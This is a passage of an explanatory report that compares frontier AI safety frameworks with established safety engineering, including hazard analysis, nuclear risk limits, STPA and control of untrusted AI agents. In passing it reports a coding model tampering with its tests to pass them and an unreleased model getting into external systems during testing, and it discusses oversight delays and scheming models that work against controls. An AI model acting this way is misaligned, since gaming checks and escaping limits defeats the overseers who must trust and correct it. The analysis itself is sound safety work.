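# How frontier AI safety researchers answer the charge that they bypass established safety assurance

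## What does the established-assurance critique claim?

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe, before it enters service and for as long as it runs. Established assurance is the set of methods for doing this that aviation, nuclear power, rail and the process industries (chemicals, oil and gas) have built up over many decades, often after accidents.

The companies that build the most capable AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have mostly taken a different approach. Their products are general-purpose models, which are not built for a single task and which customers use in settings the developer never specified. Since 2023 these companies have published their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for assessing and limiting the severe risks of their most capable models.

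Some safety engineers object that these frameworks bypass established assurance and so give no adequate grounds for calling a system acceptably safe. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the independent research group AI Now Institute, and her colleague Sarah Myers West develop this critique in detail in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while discarding its content.

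Some AI safety researchers answer that general capability brings dangers that established methods have no procedure for, or that no existing standard could certify a general-purpose model. Others point to the pace of model releases, or describe the company frameworks as groundwork for proper safety arguments and outside testing later. Judging these answers requires knowing what the critics claim, which requires some familiarity with the methods they want to keep.

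### How engineers show that a system is acceptably safe

The work starts with hazards, meaning anything that can cause harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. In a chemical plant or an aircraft, nobody can list the hazards just by looking, because many arise when parts that each work as designed interact badly. Engineers therefore carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the system states and interactions that could lead to harm, and for their causes. One common technique, fault tree analysis, starts from a single bad outcome, such as a loss of reactor cooling, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from each component's possible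 faults to their consequences.

The results of the search depend on the operating context, meaning the defined use, users and environment for which someone claims the system is safe. A leaking valve that is a nuisance in a water main can be deadly in a chlorine plant. An analysis for one context therefore needs fresh work before it applies to another.

Engineers can then estimate how likely each harm is, but established assurance does not leave it to them to decide whether that likelihood is acceptable. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or body is willing to bear. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which someone must act, and it derives from the tolerance. For example, if a society tolerates at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for a plant's neighbours, the plant's threshold cannot be higher than that.

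In British law, an operator whose risk is under the threshold must still reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board, and deliberately favours safety. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefit. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

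The same guide covers new technologies for which no good practice exists yet. The operator still has the same duty, even though it can't simply copy what others do. It should follow existing good practice where it applies, then ask what else would reduce the risk, with a presumption in favour of taking those measures.

Finally, the operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating context. Its top claim might be that a reactor at a named site exposes no neighbour to more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year. The operator supports this by claiming that the hazard analysis was thorough and that each hazard has a working safeguard, and supports those claims with test results, failure records and calculations. A regulator or independent assessor then looks for flaws in the argument, and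 in several industries permission to operate depends on the result of this review.

### Where the agreed limits came from

Khlaaf and West draw their idea of a legitimate limit from nuclear power, and specifically from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped to commercialise nuclear electricity, and became a pioneer of quantitative risk analysis. On their reading, Starr held that technologists should measure risks and that the public, through its representatives, should decide which risks to accept. He saw it as a mark of autocracy when a society let its technologists do both.

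Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. On a societal scale, harm is the total expected loss. On an individual scale, a burden counts for more when it falls on one person, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. He thought democracies mix the two scales, while autocracies and military organisations tend to use the societal one.

Starr put numbers to the idea. Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the level that people normally accept in routine living. As a design target he proposed 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million. The gap was there for a reason. Risk estimates for reactors are uncertain, and a designer who aims at the lower figure and misses it by a factor of a thousand still lands under the upper one. (The abstract glosses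 the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which would be 10⁻⁷, and Khlaaf and West repeat the slip.)

Starr's proposal is an awkward example of a socially agreed limit, though. He made it while at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), he based it largely on the industry's economic interest in protecting its own plants. He argued that protecting the investment would often require more safety than the public would demand. Under his proposal, the regulator would set requirements for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment and remote siting, and check that companies acted on their own interest. It was one of several proposals and did not become the American limit.

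That limit came from a slower and more public process. Shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC's advisory committee urged it to consider numerical goals, and in 1980 the committee drafted a trial set. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a draft for public comment in February 1982, issued a revised version in 1983 for a two-year evaluation, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. The main goal is that an average person living within a mile of a reactor should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk of death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. If the risk from those other accidents were 1 in 2,000 a year, the risk from a reactor accident could be at most 1 in 2 million a year. A parallel goal covers cancer deaths within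 ten miles.

Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired Britain's public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It published all the comments it received, and revised the document in 1992 after a second inquiry, into a planned station at Hinkley Point. HSE wrote the document for the general public because, it said, final judgements about a risk belong to the people who bear it and not to experts alone.

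| Who set the figure | Person at risk | Yearly chance of death | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr, 1981 | Member of the public | 1 in 10,000, with a design target of 1 in 100 million | Industry proposal |
| NRC, 1986 | Average person within a mile of a reactor | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | US policy goal |
| HSE, 1988–92 | Worker in any industry | 1 in 1,000 | Just about tolerable |
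| HSE, 1988–92 | Member of the public near any large plant | 1 in 10,000 | Most that people should tolerate |
| HSE, 1988–92 | Member of the public near a new nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark |
| HSE, 1988–92 | Any individual | 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

This history supports Khlaaf and West on who should decide, but it fits less well with the idea that a society agrees on its limits before deploying a technology. In 1954 Congress told the nuclear regulator to ensure "adequate protection" without defining the phrase. For roughly three decades after that, according to the NRC history, American regulators judged reactors without directly answering how safe is safe enough. They relied on cautious assumptions, containment and distance from towns. The 1983 version of the NRC's safety goals left out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk, and even in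 1986 the NRC did not intend its goals to be the sole basis for a licence. American nuclear power therefore spent a long time under established assurance without an agreed numerical limit, though a public regulator could refuse a licence throughout.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's came first, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. The frameworks began as voluntary, but laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance.

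Nine of the twelve frameworks make central use of capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger a requirement for stronger safeguards. The developer first identifies threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI model to a catastrophe. The most common involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each route, the developer describes the ability a model would need, then tests new models for it. If a model has the ability or comes close, the developer must put protections in place before going further. These include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and restrictions on what users can get the model to do.

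OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* illustrates the mechanism with two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, according to the text METR reproduces, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or when, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the engineering of such a threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what level and type of safeguard is enough.

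The thresholds affect what companies do. When its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. The pause can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because an unreleased OpenAI model had already got into external systems during an internal test, and OpenAI gave both that incident and the evidence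 about Astra as reasons for urgency.

Frameworks also change fast, and some of the wording that critics attacked in early 2025 is no longer in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and much of it now concerns risk reports and their external review. These reports are published periodically and assess the overall risk from the company's models and safeguards.

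### Khlaaf and West's five claims

Khlaaf and West's April 2025 paper makes five claims, though it does not number them. Each could be true or false independently of the others.

The critique's first claim is that developers have taken over deciding how much risk from AI is tolerable. No legislature or international body has agreed on a level, and Khlaaf and West argue that developers have filled the gap with their own, which they have defended by appeal to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks. In military use, setting that level means deciding how many deaths are tolerable. The paper also rejects the popular shortcut of calling an AI system safe enough if it does no worse than the average human. AI systems fail in ways that people do not, so an equal average score is weak evidence of how much harm their failures would do.

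This is well supported as a description of who decides. OpenAI's own leaders judge when a risk is "sufficiently" small. New rules have so far confirmed this arrangement more than they have changed it. In the passages METR quotes, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses, and the EU's code of practice has signatories define their own risk tiers. The motive that Khlaaf and West ascribe to developers is much harder to establish, but the other four claims do not depend on it.

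The critique's second claim is that capability thresholds have replaced hazard analysis. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a hazard analysis looks for what can go wrong when a particular system runs in a particular place, even when everybody means well. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, testing the model's knowledge of pathogens doesn't show how often it will drop an allergy from a summary, or whether a tired doctor will notice. Khlaaf and West complain that broad capability evaluations are displacing the search for such failures, even where companies offer their models for defence work.

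Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives the critics some support. He finds that frontier companies do not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying and analysing hazards. He applied Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for ways that giving, omitting or mistiming a control action could be dangerous, to a published scenario for controlling an untrusted AI system. He found causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss.

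Threat models are a partial form of hazard analysis, so it is too strong to say that hazard analysis has been replaced. Google DeepMind, for example, derives its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. Their coverage is limited, because the developer picks a handful of paths, most of them leading to catastrophe, and publishes no systematic method for finding the rest. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds, not in place of them. Khlaaf and West themselves accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations.

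The third claim is that nobody can show that a system is safe without specifying its operating context. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against its airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving "vehicles" in general. Military testers check whether a system meets its safety specification (verification) and whether it does its job in its real environment without unacceptable risk (validation). They can't do either until someone has written down the specification and the environment. A high score on a set of general puzzles therefore gives a commander little reason to trust the same model to choose targets.

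The critics' examples come from press reports on the war in Gaza. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models handle Arabic poorly. A separate algorithm used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without accounting for phones that were off or children who had none. This algorithm was not a general-purpose model, but it is still a good example of the problem. Counting phones more accurately would not have helped, because the error was in treating the number of phones as the number of people.

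The fourth claim is that developers borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the methods behind them. One version of Google DeepMind's framework included a safety case with red-team validation, for which the company would set a robustness target based on the safety case itself. Khlaaf and West argue that the target should instead come from a risk threshold, which should be based on a society's risk tolerance, and that the safety case should then show that the system meets the target. They also object that the framework treats a safety case as one mitigation measure, when making the case is how engineers find the hazards in the first place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related complaint about the safety cases that AI researchers have drafted since.

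The meaning of "red-teaming" has drifted similarly. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards, usually without stating the context needed to determine which outputs are hazards. Khlaaf and West think developers probably wanted something closer to stress testing, in which engineers feed a system extreme or fringe inputs.

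Critics worry about the changed meaning of "safety case" because officials responsible for a weapon's safety may see the term in a file, assume that the system complies with military standards, and approve it.

The fifth claim is that developers' safety claims lack quantified targets and independent scrutiny. Their frameworks contain assurances that a model will not, for instance, "cause large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and West point out that the developers neither define "catastrophe" nor attach a probability to it. They contrast this with established measures such as the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. These levels grade how reliably a safety function must work. Outsiders also cannot easily check the developers' claims, because companies keep their models secret and classification adds further secrecy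 once a model goes into military use.

The demand for numbers is the weaker half of the critique. HSE accepts that inspectors often settle ALARP questions by professional judgement without any calculation, and the NRC intended its numerical guidelines to aid judgement, not replace it. A missing number therefore does not disqualify a safety argument. Wording an assurance so loosely that no evidence could count against it is a more serious fault, and the developers' phrases that Khlaaf and West quote come close to that. The demand for scrutiny has firmer precedent, since in both the British and American nuclear cases the body that judged the risk did not run the plant.

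### From defence to general release

The critique's main claim is that frontier safety frameworks give no adequate grounds for calling a system acceptably safe, because no developer has shown, for a defined operating context and against a limit set by someone else, that it has found and controlled the system's hazards.

Khlaaf and West direct this critique at defence and other safety-critical uses, and the AI Now Institute summarises their paper as a warning about national security. One of the institutions the paper criticises is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group tasked with creating a way to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. The task force chose capability evaluations over the military's existing test procedures, and its work ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid" experimentation. The critique is strongest in defence, where everything that established assurance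 needs is available. The system has a purpose, a user and an environment, so a contractor who offers a model for target selection cannot claim that the operating context is unknown. The US military also has a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, with thresholds for acceptable risk.

Khlaaf has publicly extended the same argument to the general release of models. In press comments that the AI Now Institute reproduces, she faults Anthropic's safety policy for focusing, since its first version, on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current technology, such as everyday chatbot errors. She also calls the company's safety image a "veneer". The paper gives this extension some support, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other and the frameworks it criticises were never limited to defence.

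Parts of the argument also apply to models released to the public. The objections to developers setting their own risk tolerance and to loosely worded assurances hold whoever the customer is. The demand for an operating context is harder to apply, because a model on general release has thousands of contexts, most of them unknown at release. If nobody can show safety without a context, a developer might analyse the likeliest uses, leave that work to the businesses that build on the model, or hold the model back. Khlaaf and West do not choose between these options, and did not need to for their purpose.

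AI safety researchers mostly did not write the relevant arguments as replies to this paper. Some predate it, and others address regulators, standards bodies or fellow researchers. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. The closest is *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), published the following month, which cites earlier work by Khlaaf. It accepts that many technical fields within AI safety are examples of safety engineering, but rejects what it calls the Engineering Conception, which defines AI safety by its continuity with safety engineering. It argues that this definition would exclude projects that aim to prevent harm from AI by other means. This argument concerns the boundaries of the field, so one could accept it and still think that a company's framework gives inadequate grounds for calling its model safe.

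## Does general capability create hazards that established methods miss?

Defenders of new methods argue that general-purpose models bring hazards for which established assurance has no procedure, so developers had to devise their own. Critics reply that these hazards are less new than they look, and that engineers already know how to analyse systems that cause harm without malfunctioning.

### Harm from a model that works as built

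Functional safety, the part of established assurance that IEC 61508 covers, deals with what happens when a safety function fails. For example, a relief valve on a boiler should open at a set pressure. Engineers work out how it could stick shut, what would happen if it did, and how reliable it has to be. They can do this because someone has specified what the valve is for.

A general-purpose model can do serious harm without any component failing, so an engineer searching for failed components would find none. The model may give a criminal competent help with a cyberattack. A coding model may tamper with its tests because its training rewarded passing them rather than fixing the program. A model may also have a dangerous ability that nobody specified or thought to look for.

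Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make this reply most directly in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into smaller events, estimates the chance of each, and combines the estimates. If a plant has two independent backup pumps and each fails 1 time in 100, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. This works for a power grid because it consists of generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like that. Its decision procedure emerged from training, nobody can read it directly, and it changes with each new release. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and they call the result a "fundamentally different class of hazard".

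The comparison is exaggerated for most deployed models, because their weights stay fixed between updates. But the system around the weights changes from day to day as users connect new tools and the model saves more notes.

A second difficulty is the lack of a list of the ways a language model might fail. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and its analysts could name the ways a reactor might fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that analysts cannot do the same for language models, which operate in open-ended settings and can produce errors that look like correct answers.

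Failure statistics are scarce too, and the shortage may get worse. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether an attack involved AI. As attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see, researchers also lose the baseline of attacks made without AI that they would need to measure its contribution.

### The critics' answer

Khlaaf and West deny that misuse is a novel problem, since governments have worried about the spread of nuclear weapons for decades and criminals have long used ordinary software. They also argue that established safety covers more than breakdowns. They define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings hazardously, even when the hazard comes from what the system is meant to do. They grant that a new technology often forces engineers to adapt their methods. Khlaaf proposed such an adaptation herself in 2023 when, as Mylius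 notes, she suggested using STPA to study emergent behaviour in AI-based systems.

The two precedents are weaker evidence than they seem. Misuse of nuclear technology is an old problem, but governments, rather than reactor safety engineers, have dealt with it through treaties, inspections and export controls that depend on tracking scarce material. Security specialists and the police have dealt with cybercrime. Khlaaf and West themselves say that broad misuse is not a hazard or failure mode in the traditional safety engineering sense. A developer could therefore follow a functional safety standard fully and still release a model that helps someone plan an attack. Testing models for dangerous abilities fills this gap, even if relying on it has other problems.

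The critics have a much stronger case on harm that occurs when no component has failed. Engineers faced that problem long before language models existed, and at least two of their methods address it.

### Two methods for systems that do harm without failing

STPA, which Mylius applied to an untrusted AI system, rests on the idea that accidents happen when controllers fail to keep a system within safe limits. A controller can be a person, a program or a whole department. Suppose an aircraft's software blocks reverse thrust on a flooded runway because its sensors indicate that the plane is still in the air. Every part has done what its designers specified, and the plane runs off the end. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe the method in four steps:

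1. The analysts list the losses that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. They then identify the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, such as "the aircraft must be able to brake whenever it is on the ground".
2. They map who controls what, including every command and every piece of feedback. Each controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, meaning how it decides.
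3. They take each command and ask whether harm could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each way of causing harm is an unsafe control action.
4. They work out why a controller might act unsafely. In the aircraft's case, the process model was wrong. The explanations, called loss scenarios, show where the design needs further constraints.

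The other method comes from the car industry. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers faults in electronics. It gave little help with a driver-assistance system that misreads the scene even though its camera has no fault. ISO therefore published a separate document on the "safety of the intended functionality", first as a specification in 2019 and then as the standard ISO 21448 in 2022.

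An emergency braking system might mistake steam from a manhole for a solid object and brake hard on a clear road. Under ISO 21448, engineers first specify what the system should do and where it will operate. They identify harmful behaviour, in this case needless braking at speed, and set criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable. Next they look for the limitation that causes the behaviour (the sensor can't tell steam from a solid) and the conditions that trigger it (steam rising from a manhole on a cold morning). They might then add a second kind of sensor or restrict the speeds at which the system acts. They test the new design on the hazardous situations they know about, and drive or simulate many more kilometres to find ones they don't. After release, they monitor the system and add each new case to the analysis.

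The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them, and the engineers' job is to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. The standard is largely about finding unknown hazards, but the reply about general capability often assumes that established assurance has no place for them.

A business that puts a general-purpose model to one use could follow the same steps. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, the limitation might be that the model drops details from long records, and the trigger might be an allergy that appears only once, on page forty. A simple fix could be to copy the allergy field into the summary without using the model. The process is harder for the model's developer because it begins with a specification of the intended function, and "answer whatever the user asks" does not narrow the search for limitations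 and triggers. The standard also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, such as a criminal asking the model for help.

### An STPA pass over an agent with tools

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by sending email or running code. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapted STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

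The analysis starts with the people involved and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one loss is the leak of private information. Other attendees value timely notice of changes to a meeting, so another loss is a late or missing update. The corresponding hazards are an outgoing email containing private details and a changed event that attendees don't know about. In the control structure, the user instructs the agent, the agent commands the calendar and the email service, and the list of events comes back as feedback.

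Doshi and colleagues then go from harmful behaviour to requirements without listing unsafe control actions for each command. For the email command, that step would look like this:

| Question | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| What if the agent does not send the email? | It moves a meeting and tells nobody | Every change to an event must lead to an email |
| What if it does send the email? | The email mentions the user's medical appointment | No email may contain details that the recipient has no right to see |
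| What if the timing or order is wrong? | It announces a new time that the calendar then rejects | The email must follow a successful change |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | It tells two of five attendees, or emails them all repeatedly | Each attendee must get one email per change |

Doshi and colleagues motivate their work with an example about a medical appointment. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when he already has a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, the user agrees, and the email announcing the change reveals the reason. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended. Testing the tools one at a time would not reveal the problem, because it arises from reading the calendar and then writing to somebody else.

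The constraints are useful because software outside the agent can enforce them. In the proposed design, a separate checker intercepts each tool call and uses labels marking data as private or public to decide whether to block it, allow it or ask the user. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of this design in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email, but found no violations once the constraints were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The result applies to the formal model and has not been tested in a working product, but it is a stronger kind of assurance than training the agent to be discreet.

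Step four, where the analyst has to explain why the agent would act unsafely, is difficult for a language model. She can read the rules of ordinary software, or find out what a human assistant knew and was told to do, but a language model has no process model that she can inspect in this way. She may guess that it repeated the appointment's title because the listing tool returned every detail and the model did not classify the title as sensitive, but she can't say which other titles would have the same effect, or how often. The sensible response is to assume the worst and put the constraint outside the model, as Doshi and colleagues do. But somebody still has to label the title as private, and if a language model does the labelling, the analyst can't say which titles it will mislabel, or how often.

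The other obstacle is the wide scope of general-purpose agents, which Doshi and colleagues say makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements. They therefore chose an agent with a single task. Private data can leave their calendar agent only by email or through an event that others can see. If the agent also had a web browser and could write programs, data could leave through any web form or script. Unknown abilities are worse, because the analysis starts from the commands that the analysts believe the agent can give. If they don't know that the agent can break into Bob's account, they will leave that possibility out of the table, and probably only a test of the model's abilities would reveal it.

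### What analysts have found in frontier systems

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a composite AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own software. They asked how the company could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. They set aside fault trees, which assume failed parts and a clear triggering event, and HAZOP, a chemical industry technique in which a team considers deviations from a design's intent, because it assumes a well-defined process. So some established methods do fit badly, as frontier safety researchers argue, but of the three methods applied, the two that concern how controls are designed, including STPA, needed little adaptation.

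One of the eight hazards identified using STPA is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe control action that can lead to it is stopping the agent too late. Where companies publish a figure, the delay between an agent finishing a task and a human looking at a flagged case is about 30 minutes, long enough for an agent to do a lot. No test of the model would reveal this fault, because it lies in the timing of the oversight.

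A companion method, which checks whether a planned control structure is complete, found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published frameworks. The public documents name someone with the authority to widen a model's internal use before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to narrow it again. They also don't identify who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use or who reports incidents to the regulator. Carlucci and colleagues note that people may hold these roles without the public knowing.

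The third method looks for harm that builds up through ordinary variation in how people work. Its results suggested, for instance, that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code will tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. The team did have to change this method, which assumes that technology behaves consistently. It also assumes that nobody is working against the controls, which would be false if a model were scheming.

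These findings have no probabilities or rankings, and nobody outside the companies can confirm them without operating data. Different analysts might also have modelled the system differently. A language model proposed many of the candidate scenarios, which introduces its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool of this type and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors.

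Developers could remedy most of this internally, and the effort required does not look prohibitive. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to analyze the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Probabilistic methods have progressed less evenly. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the structure of the nuclear technique but drop its precise failure rates. Assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and trace paths from these to harm and from harm back to them. They then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, which may span a factor of ten, and record the assumptions behind each estimate so that others can challenge it.

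In cybersecurity, researchers have gone as far as quantifying the risk from AI misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Human experts and experts simulated by language models then judged how an AI model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change those figures.

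It is worth separating the factors because increases in them multiply. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, the loss more than doubles, to $45 million. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study found that AI increased risk across the types of attack, in some by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part. A single capability threshold would not distinguish these cases, though they call for different defences.

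The numbers in current risk models depend heavily on judgement. Jackson and colleagues note that most of these models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs that might be related. For example, an AI system that helps with one step of an attack may well help with the next.

Carlucci and colleagues considered the same approach for loss of control but rejected it because there is no accepted way to break such an event into steps, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of a model's tendencies are still immature. Established techniques therefore transfer best to misuse by people, at least in cybersecurity, where decades of records show how attackers behave, and worst to models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The critics are right that misuse has a long history, so the researchers' claim that the hazards are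 new is stronger for unintended goals.

### Which gaps are new, and which did developers create?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford University, is the fullest attempt to list the gaps. It goes through risk management stage by stage and identifies 39 unsolved problems. It attributes 8 to a lack of scientific consensus and 12 to poor implementation of agreed practices. The other 19 involve "misalignment with or challenges to" traditional risk management. Because that category covers both technologies that may be hard to manage with a sound method and companies that may not follow one, the count alone does not settle the dispute.

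The discussion of individual problems is more informative, and several of them do come from the technology. Analysts have to anticipate events with no precedent, and incident databases over-represent whatever attracted publicity. It is hard to draw a boundary around a model that other companies modify and build into their own products. Many safeguards are too recent to have a track record, and much of the harm appears only after a model becomes part of a larger system. The nearest equivalent to designing a hazard out is removing dangerous material from the training data, which seems able to prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

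Other gaps come from developers' choices. Like the critics, Ziosi and colleagues fault developers for relying on capability thresholds, which weakens the link between a safeguard and the accident it should prevent. Many companies measure a new model's risk against a moving baseline, such as a competitor's latest release, so each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising. The frameworks often lack safety margins and rarely explain how to combine separate risks into an overall judgement.

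Established safety standards already require manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier models are immature, but they class the failure to consider misuse properly as an implementation problem. They report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the frameworks are needed because of misuse.

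A small circle of people produced much of this evidence. Wisakanto also co-wrote the reviews by Jackson and by Ziosi, and Jakub Kryś of the research group SaferAI worked on the studies by Jackson, Carlucci and Barrett. Their agreement therefore counts for less than agreement among separate teams would. Still, these researchers take catastrophic risk from AI seriously and argue that the technology poses new problems, and they have responded by adapting established methods. None proposes abandoning them.

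The car industry did much the same when it added ISO 21448 and kept ISO 26262. Novelty justifies tests for abilities that nobody specified, constraints that hold whatever the model does, and rough likelihood ranges where there is no record of failures. Novelty is no reason to skip a hazard analysis of the company's own monitoring, review and shutdown arrangements, because that analysis does not require understanding the inside of a neural network. Carlucci and colleagues did a first version of it using only public documents.

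## Do adversaries make safety engineering the wrong model?

STPA and ISO 21448 mainly address harm that nobody intends. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris argued that safety engineering is a poor guide to the risks that most worry AI companies, because those risks come from adversaries. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to safely use AI models that may be untrustworthy.

### Why an adversary changes the problem

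Shlegeris was writing for AI safety researchers whose plans for AI companies centred on safety cases. He argued that aircraft are hard to make safe because they have so many parts. Engineers understand the parts and can test them, so most of their work is managing how the parts combine and keeping failures rare under realistic conditions. In an AI system, the software around the model will probably be fairly simple, and the main difficulty is that nobody understands one or a few of the components. Every risk that companies want to address with safety cases also involves an adversary, who may be a user or the model itself.

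An adversary undermines the probability estimates that safety engineers rely on. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance that two backup pumps fail together holds only if the failures are independent. A saboteur who wants the plant to overheat will disable both, and the estimate doesn't measure how likely that is. Test results also become less useful. If a component works 3,000 times in a row under conditions typical of its use, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000 under those conditions. But an attacker will look for unusual conditions that make it fail and create them.

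Nuclear regulation offers Shlegeris some support. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals and deals with attackers separately. It requires plants to withstand a defined attacking force and stages mock raids to test whether they can.

He thought information security was also a poor guide. It has adversaries, but in his view most of its difficulty again comes from complexity.

The argument about adversaries applies to fewer risks than the critique does. It concerns the catastrophic risks in company frameworks, which usually involve an adversary. No attacker was involved when an algorithm in Gaza treated the number of phones as the number of people, or in the example of the calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment. Developers can't cite adversaries as a reason to skip analyzing such failures.

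### What the replies established

Readers challenged the argument in the comments beneath the post, and Shlegeris gave ground on two points.

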